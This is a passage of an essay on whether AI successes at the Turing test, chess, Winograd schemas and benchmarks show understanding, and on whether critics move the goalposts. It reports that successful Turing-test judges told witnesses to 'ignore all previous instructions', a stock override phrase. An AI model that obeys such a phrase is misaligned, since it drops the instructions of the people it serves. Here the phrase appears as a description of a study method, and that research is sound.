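Turing did not claim that a machine that passed his test would have a mind. The philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing thought the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He expected usage to change until people could speak of thinking machines without being contradicted. Someone who denies that today's chatbots think may be disappointing that expectation, but is not retracting any claim Turing made.

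Critics rejected the Turing test before any machine had passed it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word, and concluded that good answers don't prove understanding. Critics who use this argument today are repeating an objection made decades before current AI systems existed. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schemas as a replacement for the test.

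In 1985 the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test, arguing that nothing could pass an unrestricted version without being able to do indefinitely many other things that we would all call intelligent. But he insisted that the judges had to probe hard. Rapaport reports that Dennett still distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing" in 2023.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, ran that experiment. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) described two studies with a five-minute limit on each game, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a third with fifteen-minute games. The judge used a split screen to write to a person and a program at the same time, in messages of up to 300 characters, and then had to say which was the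 person. For the shorter studies, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each participant played four rounds as judge and four as the human witness. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

Some of the language models received only a brief instruction to convince the judge that they were human and practical information about the game. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. As a control, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. If judges could not recognise ELIZA as a machine, their failure to recognise the language models would be very weak evidence that those models could pass as human.

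The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not run |
| GPT-5 with persona | not run | not run | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not run |
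| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not run |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not run |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73% of the time, the figure that made headlines. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their idea of how people and machines behave, and a program can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. They also allow that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. The fifteen-minute study answers the complaint that judges needed more time, at least for conversations of that length. It used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

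Turing expected judges to be wrong at least 30% of the time, a lower threshold than the 50% that Jones and Bergen used. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 fooled judges in 36% of the five-minute games and LLaMa-3.1 in 38%, so both met his prediction about 25 years late.

The experiment is good evidence that a program can pass for a human stranger in a chat, but it hardly tests Dennett's claim, because few of the judges asked the kind of probing questions he had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo or a casual phrase.

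Bergen has since said, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the result forces us to rethink what the test measures, which is increasingly humanlikeness. This view predates the result. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), which he wrote with Jones, had already concluded that intelligence, narrowly conceived, was not enough to pass. In that study, GPT-4's best prompt fooled 49.7% of judges, while real people convinced 66%. Their *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) repeated the point after a version with only one witness at a time, in which GPT-4 scored 54% and people 67%.

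### Descartes's demand for generality

The oldest criterion dates from 1637 and has not changed since. In the *Discourse on the Method*, René Descartes considered a machine that looked and acted like a human being, and gave two ways to tell it apart from a real person.

Speech was one of these achievements. Descartes could not imagine a machine arranging words in different ways to answer the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He could imagine a machine that uttered words, even one that asked what you wanted if you touched it in one place and cried out in pain if you touched it in another.

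The other was range, because a machine that did many things as well as we do, or better, would still fail at others and so reveal that it did not act from knowledge. Reason, he wrote, is a "universal instrument" that serves in every situation, whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that it was "morally impossible", meaning impossible in practice, for one machine to contain enough arrangements to act in all the circumstances of life as reason lets us act.

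Deep Blue and AlphaGo are the sort of machine Descartes expected. He remarked that a clock measures time more accurately than we can with all our wisdom, and a chess computer is similar. A philosopher who was unimpressed by both victories for Descartes's reasons would not have been changing the standard after the fact.

Language models are a bigger problem for his view. They respond to the meaning of most of what people type, so on an ordinary reading they have passed the speech test or come very close. They also undermine his argument about range, which assumed that each action needs its own mechanism. A trained network uses the same set of numbers to reply to sentences nobody foresaw, write poems and correct programs.

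Descartes's conclusion might hold even without his argument. The judges who did best in the Turing test experiment said something bizarre or used a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Descartes would have suggested roughly the same approach, although Jones and Bergen caution that few judges tried it and that those who did may simply have been more skilful. The persona also matters, because a system with a universal instrument should have worked out for itself that a shy teenager would be convincing. Bergen concludes that the models could appear human but had less of "the ability to figure out what it would take". Jones and Bergen did not run GPT-5 without the persona, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models still need it.

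A criterion can also remain unchanged because nothing could ever meet it. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. Descartes's demand is better than Jefferson's because anyone can watch a machine succeed or fail. But he never said how many of life's circumstances a machine must handle, so a defender can always point to another failure, even though people fail in some circumstances too.

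### Do people redefine humanity under pressure?

Hofstadter and the other commentators are a handful of unusual people. The goalpost reading also relies on the claim that we revise our standards when a machine threatens our place, which psychologists can test on anyone.

Santoro and Monin published the best-known test in 2023. They listed twenty human attributes. Ten were abilities that people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that 200 people surveyed broadly agreed with this division. About 800 others then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human.

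Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. The result held up in further experiments, including one in which participants were only told that AI was improving. The four experiments had nearly 5,000 participants in total. Simmons and the psychologists' own summary both give the direction of the shift but not its size, and with that many participants even a slight difference can be statistically reliable.

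Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the abilities that humans share with AI, but participants who read about AI still thought logic as essential to being human as the others did. Those who read about AI instead put more emphasis on attributes they saw as distinctively human, whereas Hofstadter had downgraded chess. Santoro and Monin call their finding the "AI effect", but that term usually refers to the downgrading they did not find. Because the study asked about being human, its results don't show what people would accept as evidence of understanding.

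The participants also read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Later studies used other designs, so they are not replications, and several suggest the opposite. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone found that after exposure to language models people considered attributes of mind less unique to humans, though they also rated their own minds more highly. For *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. Respondents rated how far humans and AI can plan and act on purpose, and how far each can feel, on scales from 0 to 10. The gap between the human and AI ratings, used as a measure of human uniqueness, averaged about 3.8 points for planning and 6 for feeling. For each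 extra point on a five-point scale of AI use, the gap was 0.6 points smaller for planning and 0.8 smaller for feeling, almost entirely because heavier users rated AI higher. The survey can't show that using AI caused this, and its measure of use included unlocking a phone with one's face.

Research on robots may explain the conflict. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when people encounter machines with social and emotional abilities, they attribute something like a human mind to the machines and then judge actual people to be less human. PsyPost describes an experiment in which the effect reversed when the robot had powers such as X-ray vision, and people seemed more human by comparison. Perhaps readers before ChatGPT pictured AI as alien and contrasted people with it, while people who chat with a language model every day see a resemblance. Nobody has yet tested this by running Santoro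 and Monin's procedure on both groups.

Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, warns against the biased belief that human thought works like a language model, which he calls LLMorphism. He suggests that people reach it by reasoning backwards: if language models can speak like us, perhaps we think like them. He supports this with argument and reports no experiment on how common the belief is. The warning is fair to anyone who concludes from the milestones that much of mind was only task, because a machine may produce the same result by a different method, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching 200 million positions a second.

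### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake and see a mind in a very simple program. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA in 1966. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords, swapping the pronouns and repeating the user's sentence. When a woman typed "my boyfriend made me come here", it replied "your boyfriend made you come here". When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase.

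Some users confided in ELIZA and attributed understanding to it even though they knew how it worked. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was appalled, and later wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Psychologists and computer scientists now call this the ELIZA effect. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the name, noticed that many users protected the illusion by avoiding questions that would have confused the program. A judge in a Turing test who sticks to small talk may do the same without meaning to.

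In the 2023 Turing test, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, fooled 22% of judges, slightly more than GPT-3.5, which fooled 20%. In the five-minute games with two witnesses, judges picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time. When Jones and Bergen read the reasons these judges gave, they found that many had picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. ELIZA didn't match these judges' idea of how a modern chatbot behaves; they had not seen understanding in it, as credulous users once did.

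People now commonly attribute mental capacities to language models. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other beings. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though below adults, and below everything except robots for experience. Whether a news story described the model in human or computational terms made no difference to the ratings. Some of these people may be right about thinking, which is in dispute. But if ordinary judgement errs in both directions, people's refusal to see a mind in a machine, or their insistence on seeing one, is by itself weak evidence about whether the machine has one.

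### What a retreat can teach

Togelius thinks we should let the goalposts move and learn from each move. He describes the history of AI as a "prolonged deconstruction of our concept of intelligence" and thinks it has taught us more than psychology has about what intelligence is and isn't. In his view, GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a system can write at least superficially coherent text without being generally intelligent.

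Hardly anyone saw general intelligence in Deep Blue's method, so its victory showed that a chess champion doesn't need it. To draw the same conclusion about coherent writing from GPT-3, we have to assume that GPT-3 lacked general intelligence, as Togelius does. That assumption was reasonable in 2020, when a few questions would expose the model's limits, but for better systems it needs to be argued for. The finding from the Turing test experiment is safer because it is based on the judges' questions and not on a theory about the machine. It showed that having the right tone helps more than knowing a lot when trying to pass for a person in a short chat with a stranger.

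Togelius goes further than most people who accept the task reading. He suspects that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in us. People have a collection of strategies for problems in a world that they largely built to suit themselves, and our brains would probably be hopeless at vast numbers of other problems. If so, Descartes was wrong about people as well as machines, because nobody has a universal instrument. Descartes could answer that he asked only for competence in "all the occurrences of life", and that life contains few of the problems Togelius has in mind. On that view, the right comparison is between a machine and an ordinary adult on the things adults have to deal with, including those that neither has been prepared for.

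## Is the repeated retreat evidence against a specifically human understanding?

If a critic says that a task needs understanding and that a certain machine has none, the critic is in effect predicting that the machine will fail. If the machine succeeds, the critic was wrong about the task or about the machine, but the success alone doesn't show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about experiments in 1906. Scientists derive a prediction from several assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one.

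A critic can also keep both claims by denying that the machine really did the task. According to Astral Codex Ten, when a language model first solved the Winograd schemas, some prominent researchers suggested that the schemas had been in its training text. Anyone can test this by writing new schemas, and the objection weakens each time a model solves them. Once nobody disputes the success, the critic has to give up one of the two claims.

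### Why people gave up the claim about chess

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, most commentators decided they had been wrong about chess. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) noticed many people "rushing to assure us" that the program was not actually intelligent. They could be confident because they knew roughly how it worked.

Kasparov had changed his mind in a similar way a year earlier. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he describes how, in February 1996, Deep Blue offered him a pawn for no immediate return. A person might do that to get a better position, but he thought a computer never would, because computers judged positions mainly by counting material. He felt "a new kind of intelligence across the table". He later learned that the program had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back, so it had not sacrificed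 anything. This reassured him, though he admitted he had no time to work out whether the same move can be intelligent when a person makes it and unintelligent when a machine does.

Intelligence may always turn out to have unintelligent parts, as Astral Codex Ten suggests, so seeing the mechanism isn't enough to rule it out. But Kasparov had also learned that Deep Blue relied on stored openings and had to calculate when it left them. In a later game he slightly changed the order of moves in a familiar opening, and the program failed to find a good plan. He could tell where the machine would fail from how it worked, which is much better evidence that it lacked understanding than disappointment at seeing the machinery.

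Herbert Simon knew how Deep Blue worked too, and he kept the claim about chess. In a New York Times report, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said that Deep Blue was thinking, because thinking consists partly of knowing where to look and Deep Blue could recognise and discard useless moves. In the same report, John Searle called chess mathematically trivial because every position has a best move, whether or not people can find it. Simon and Searle disagreed about what counts as thought, and another game of chess wouldn't have settled that disagreement.

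### One system, many tasks

The choice is harder with language models, partly because nobody can explain their answers as fully as engineers could explain Deep Blue's pawn move. Even Leon Bergen, one of the four academics who argued in *Nature* that general intelligence has arrived, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

The breadth of a single system's abilities also matters. Deep Blue played chess and AlphaGo played Go, so AlphaGo's victory gave nobody a reason to credit Deep Blue with more understanding. When one language model passes the bar exam, holds a conversation and writes a working program, all three successes bear on the claim that this machine lacks understanding. A critic who keeps that claim has to admit being wrong three times about which tasks require understanding. Whether three such mistakes are much less likely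 than one depends on how they are related.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a critic thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a machine lacks understanding. The critic also names five tasks and gives each a 0.7 probability of requiring understanding. Assume that a machine with understanding always succeeds, and that a machine without it succeeds at exactly the tasks that don't require it. Now suppose the machine succeeds at all five.

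Let q be the probability that a machine without understanding would do this. By Bayes' rule, the critic's probability that the machine lacks understanding should now be

0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1).

If the critic's errors about the tasks are independent, a mistake about the bar exam does not change the chance that the critic was also wrong about olympiad mathematics. Each task has a 0.3 chance of not needing understanding, so q is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. The formula then gives about 0.02, so the critic should be nearly certain that the machine understands.

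But perhaps the five judgements are either all right or all wrong, because the critic made them all for the same reason. Then q is just 0.3, and the probability that the machine lacks understanding is about 0.73.

| Successes so far | Machine lacks understanding, if errors are independent | Machine lacks understanding, if judgements stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
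| 2 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

The critic's opinion of the tasks can change too, depending on whether errors in judging them are independent. If they are, the probability that any one task needs understanding falls only from 0.70 to 0.69, because the critic concludes instead that the machine probably understands. If the judgements are either all right or all wrong, it falls to 0.19. So critics with the same initial opinions can see the same five successes and end up with something like the stronger goalpost reading or something like the task reading.

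Deep Blue fits the same formula. Someone who had studied the program might have assigned a probability of 0.999 to the claim that it lacked understanding and 0.7 to the claim that chess needs understanding. After the victory, the first probability would still have been above 0.99, while the second would have fallen to about 0.002. A success most lowers the probability of whichever claim had less support beforehand.

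Few people would be sure whether the errors are independent. Suppose the critic sees a one-in-ten chance that the judgements are all right or all wrong together, and otherwise treats the errors as independent. After five successes, the critic's probability that the machine lacks understanding would be 0.22, about ten times the figure for full independence. Further successes of the same kind would barely change it, since even an endless run would leave it at 0.21. So people who disagree about whether the judgements share a flaw would do better to look for the flaw than to wait for the next milestone, which won't resolve their disagreement.

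### A possible common error

The most plausible common error is that critics judged every task by what a person needs to do it. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, whereas AI systems can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same to us. A law graduate who can explain a contract can usually say what would happen without one of its clauses. People see that graduates use understanding to pass the bar exam and infer that the exam requires it. They reason the same way about proofs and conversation, so if the inference is unsound, it is unsound in each case.

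Mitchell adds that tests written for people contain unstated assumptions, for instance that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. On one programming benchmark, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on questions from before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* makes the general point that a score reflects both what a system can do and what it has already met, and that outsiders can't separate the two because the training text is neither public nor fixed. The same enormous body of text helps a model with law, mathematics and small talk, so it can raise scores on all of them at once.

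It helps less with what people don't write down. A contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The explanation offered there is that models learn from written opinions, which often leave out some of the judges' reasons.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses a related assumption, that machines progress in a line from narrow skills to human-level intelligence and then beyond it. Someone who assumes this will expect a machine that can solve olympiad problems to have mastered everything that people find easier. The philosopher Susan Schneider rejects the assumption and describes "savant" systems, which far exceed people in some areas and fall far below them in others.

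These are reasons to suspect a common error, but they don't establish one. GPT-4 is an old system, and its decline on later questions doesn't show how much of a newer model's success depends on exposure. Law graduates also learn from books. Critics could explain any success by saying that people misjudged what the task required, so they need to show the misjudgement in particular cases, as Kasparov did when he found the position that Deep Blue couldn't handle.

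### How people choose milestones

People also choose milestones because they can be scored. When Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 after winning one game, the forecaster Paul Saffo wondered in the New York Times report what the next "arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested Go, or filling in a tax return without getting an audit. Anyone can see who has won at Go or whether the tax office has ordered an audit. Nobody would choose keeping a friendship going for twenty years, because there would be no agreed way to tell whether the machine had done it.

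The list of milestones reflects a selection effect. Work that is easy to score is also easier to train a machine to do, as Wei and Karpathy argue, and some of it may need no understanding. The milestones would then be the tasks on which a machine without understanding had its best chance. Success at all of five tasks drawn at random from everything people do would be much stronger evidence than five milestones.

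The selection effect doesn't support the opposite conclusion. A machine that does understand would also reach the easily scored milestones first, because developers would still find those easier to train for and measure. The pattern of early successes fits both hypotheses, so we can't use it to choose between them.

The list of retreats is subject to a selection effect because it includes only the requirements that machines went on to meet. A critic who named ten requirements and has had to withdraw five has a mediocre record, but if people remember only those five, the critic seems to have been wrong every time. The list also groups critics together as if they had all made the same predictions. Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls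 finding that far-fetched at the time. If his memory can be trusted, he did not have to retreat when Deep Blue won.

### When a change of criterion is fair

*Summits and Goalposts* borrows a test for goalpost moving from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who distinguished two ways of revising a theory after it fails. A progressive revision leads to new predictions, whereas a degenerating one only accommodates the failure.

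Both examples in the essay come from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet had to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, had dealt with observations that didn't fit their model by adding epicycles, small circles on which the planets moved as they travelled round larger ones. According to the essay, these additions accounted for the data after the fact but predicted nothing new.

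By this test, a critic can fairly give up the claim that chess needs thought if they say what follows from giving it up. If chess doesn't need thought, a machine could be a chess champion and be unable to do anything else, as Deep Blue was. A critic who says the same about the bar exam should also predict what a model that passes it will get wrong when advising a client, because otherwise the revision is only an ad hoc way to save their view.

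The essay offers François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles as a good revision, because Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills and built a test that machines might pass. Each later version required new abilities, such as exploring an environment and working out its goal. The best models' scores on the first version rose from about 5% in 2019 to about 80% in late 2024. Chollet's revision is still fair despite this rise, because we would have learned nothing from a test that machines could never pass.

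But Lakatos also required that some of a revised theory's new predictions come true. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. This was the same kind of revision and just as testable, but nobody ever found Vulcan. Similarly, a critic who openly names a new test after every machine success is being fair, but if machines keep passing the tests, the evidence grows against the claim that machines lack the capacity.

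People may hold a criterion long before they state it. The essay describes a seminar on friendship with chatbots, in which a student who had made friends online realised they had always assumed they would meet these friends if either travelled nearby. The student noticed this only when comparing those friends with a chatbot, which can't meet anyone. If we dismissed every criterion stated after a machine's success, we would lose criteria like this one. Lakatos's test lets us keep them, as long as they also imply something we can check.

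### The 2026 exchange

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that language models meet the standards by which we credit people with general intelligence. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they write that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". Evidence accumulates quickly if the tests have independent flaws, as in the middle column of the table above, but hardly at all if they share a flaw. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* directly objects that the tiers of evidence Chen, Belkin and colleagues use can establish general intelligence only if each test measures what they take it to measure.

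In much of their case, they reject requirements that they think people wouldn't apply to one another. Language models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories. Models have no body, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Models don't set their own goals, but the oracle at Delphi would have counted as intelligent if it had answered every question accurately, even though it spoke only when asked.

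Some of these comparisons are better than others. The one about chess masters works if the question is how well someone plays now, but not if intelligence is partly the ability to learn from little experience. In the Daily Nous discussion, Will Conner objected that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals. Conner thinks the real worry is that general intelligence may require a system to adapt to feedback from its surroundings and form new goals in new situations. Another commenter noted that a philosophy professor can usually identify the limits of their own knowledge, whereas a language model's errors are much harder to predict.

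Daniel Story accuses defenders of machine intelligence of making the standard easier to meet. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but they call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias when critics mention tasks that involve moving about. Story calls this "shifty", since their own definition took its standard from human beings.

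Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make the same accusation about the term AGI. They say it originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition, which is based on achieving goals across many environments. They argue that success on benchmarks is different, because a benchmark isolates a narrow skill and leaves out most of the surrounding circumstances, and companies can train for it. In one set of medical tests, models kept giving accurate answers when key information was missing, so they can't have reasoned from that information in those cases. They also became unstable when the questions changed slightly.

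Quattrociocchi and his colleagues also recall a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort new pictures. Quattrociocchi's group denies that this shows abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the trained context. They draw the same conclusion about language models, citing their own study in which models and people judged news sources similarly but used different criteria.

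Their argument about how much benchmarks prove is sound, but it doesn't show that the models lack flexibility. They accept that a generally intelligent system would presumably get high scores, so high scores are at least some evidence of general intelligence. Some of the failings they list, such as trouble with long chains of reasoning, describe the models of early 2026 and may not last. Their complaint that models depend on people to formulate the task and to check and correct the result is more durable, because benchmarks leave that work out.

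Critics also say that language models only interpolate, that is, they fill gaps between examples they have seen. One commenter at Leiter Reports accepted this but thought most human work, including most of science, is interpolation too. Another replied that the term is hard to apply outside simple cases. A network represents each input with so many numbers that almost any new input lies outside the region its examples cover, so by that standard it nearly always extrapolates.

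Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that developers now use the signs of intelligence as a design target. He argues that it is circular to build a system to produce those signs and then treat them as evidence that it thinks. We should say that a model which passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law. "Circular" is too strong, because students also prepare for the exam they will sit, and some of them learn law by doing so. But optimising a system to seem thoughtful makes it more likely to seem so without thinking, which makes the appearance weaker evidence of thought. This affects every test that relies on a human judge's impression, so it is another possible source of common error.

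### What the builders know

Other replies attack the comparison with people. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, says that Chen and his colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes and judge both by their outputs, when only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built the models and know their operating principle, which is statistical prediction of the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do without appealing to understanding, whereas we have no alternative explanation for what people do. He thinks we would need evidence that a machine's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour to establish that it has general intelligence.

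If "mechanism" means everything that happens inside a machine, no machine could pass that test, because its mechanism always produces its behaviour. People would fail it too if neuroscientists worked out how neurons produce speech. We would then have a complete account of human conversation that didn't mention understanding, but we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever understood anything. Vannacci may mean only the general principle of predicting text, but that explains why models produce plausible sentences, not why one model solves a given problem and another, trained on the same principle, does not.

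Tim Maudlin gives a better version at Daily Nous, where he compares judging intelligence with judging fruit. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had spent years making things that look like apples, it would be sensible to want more evidence. Similarly, he argues, it isn't bias to take into account that other people have human brains and went to school, while engineers built language models to produce humanlike text. Even if the mechanism doesn't rule out understanding, his argument holds as long as the same behaviour is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a person, which is how the worked example treats it.

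The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, denies that we need to weigh evidence to decide whether machines understand. We know that stage magicians only simulate magic, however good the show, because they use sleight of hand. Feser thinks that programs likewise only simulate understanding, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, and that better programs just give more convincing simulations. In the terms of the worked example, he puts a probability of 1 on the machine lacking understanding, and no number of successes can lower it.

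Feser hasn't changed his criterion, because he never offered a task as proof of understanding. His position depends on the claim that nothing that works on the form of symbols could grasp their meaning. The magic analogy doesn't support that claim, because we already know that sleight of hand isn't magic, while people disagree about whether processes like those in a language model could amount to understanding. One of Feser's readers objected that a child learning to speak also receives only sounds, sights and other physical signals, so Feser needs to explain how the child gets from those to meaning.

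### The charge of a double standard

The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that many of these replies make the same old mistake, in which people decide in advance that something can't be intelligent and then reclassify anything it does as imitation. His example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose 1773 book of poems appeared with a statement by eighteen prominent men that she had written it. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed her poems as "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro stresses that the moral situations are not comparable and that he is comparing only the reasoning.

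Even as a comparison of reasoning, Gilestro's example helps the critics in one respect. Wheatley was a human who had learned to read and write as other people do, so everything Jefferson knew about how people come to write poetry should have counted in her favour. He had to ignore that knowledge to reject her, whereas Maudlin asks us to use it. Maudlin's standard would have credited Wheatley at once, and it gives a language model less credit for the same poem. The example shows that prejudice can produce this kind of argument, but we still have to check whether prejudice produced each one.

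Gilestro is more persuasive about what he calls transparency bias, the habit of crediting the brain with something special because we can't see how it works. He says that finding a network had learned a general method of addition, instead of storing sums, should raise our opinion of it. He also objects that critics treat a model's training text as contamination but don't treat a person's education that way. Some critics demand that a system be right for the right reasons. He answers that experienced doctors often recognise an illness without being able to say how, and we trust them because they are usually right. He concedes that the demand has some merit, since a system that relies on a misleading clue will fail when the clue is missing, but he thinks the remedy is to test the system in new conditions.

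His account of the history is less careful. He says that critics abandoned the Turing test after machines passed it, but Searle had rejected it decades earlier. He treats the statements of many people as a single standard that shifted, though some of those people never changed their minds.

A critic can give a machine less credit than a person for the same performance and still hold both to one standard: a performance is evidence of understanding to the extent that it would be unlikely without it. A person would be very unlikely to pass the bar exam without understanding any law, because nobody can memorise enough to do it. A language model has read far more than any person, so its pass is weaker evidence. The critic would be applying a double standard if they gave the machine less credit without being able to say what makes the performance easier for it.

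The same rule applies to failures, though critics often apply it less consistently there. Early language models frequently said that "strawberry" contains two r's. As Gilestro explains, a language model receives text in chunks of several letters, something like "str", "aw" and "berry", and never receives the letters separately. Many people took the error as proof that the models didn't understand language, and it would worry us in an adult who can read. But a critic who discounts a model's bar exam result because of how the model learned should also discount this error, since it comes from the form in which the model receives text.

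Gilestro suggests asking anyone who denies that machines are intelligent what evidence would change their mind. No performance would change Feser's mind. Vannacci names evidence that, if we take his words literally, no machine could supply. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues give a testable answer: reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions, without anyone adjusting the system for each new kind of problem.

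## What happened to tests designed to measure more than skill at a task?

Quattrociocchi and his colleagues asked for reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions, which researchers had been trying to test for more than a decade. Researchers designed the Winograd schemas and the ARC puzzles to rule out the kind of narrow skill that wins at chess. Machines now do very well on both, which makes them a fairer test of the two readings than chess or the bar exam.

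### The Winograd schemas

Levesque wanted his replacement for the Turing test to be easy to mark and hard to cheat. His best-known schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

With "large", "it" means the trophy, and with "small" it means the suitcase. To see this, a reader apparently has to know how objects fit into containers. The grammar doesn't help, and a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets exactly one sentence of each pair right. Levesque also excluded sentences that word association could solve. He would not have allowed a sentence in which a racing car passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

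People get about 95% of Winograd schemas right. At the only competition, in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In 2019, the best score by a program on the standard set rose from 72.5% in May to 90.1% in November.

The successful programs were language models that had learned from large amounts of ordinary text. Researchers then trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on sentences that resembled the schemas. One team paid online workers to write about 44,000 of these. To answer a schema, a model can put each candidate in place of the pronoun and choose the version to which it gives the higher probability, without hand-written rules about objects such as suitcases. Memorised answers don't explain all of the success, because one model scored 89% on schemas that the designers had kept unpublished.

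This history comes from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues. Davis and his co-author Leora Morgenstern had helped Levesque develop the test, and Kocijan had built the system that scored 72.5%. They concluded that the test did not adequately measure common sense, although the schemas were easy to mark and people used common sense to solve them. They had judged the task by what people need to do it, an error that critics may also have made about the milestones.

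They could also point to sentences that were easier than they had intended. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can work out what "it" means just because "repaired" appears more often with "roof" than with "tree". Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set. When another group corrected for such flaws and for lenient marking, the models' scores fell significantly.

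This is a real retreat by people who had set a criterion in advance. Douglas Hofstadter did not need to retreat, because he had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the schemas without solving the problem of understanding.

Kocijan and colleagues also argued that the models still lacked reliable common sense, citing the nonsensical answers language models often gave at the time. That evidence is too old to show much about the models of 2026. Their point about the test is less dated, because a score of 90% would have been weak evidence of common sense even if the models had it.

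### Chollet's definition of intelligence

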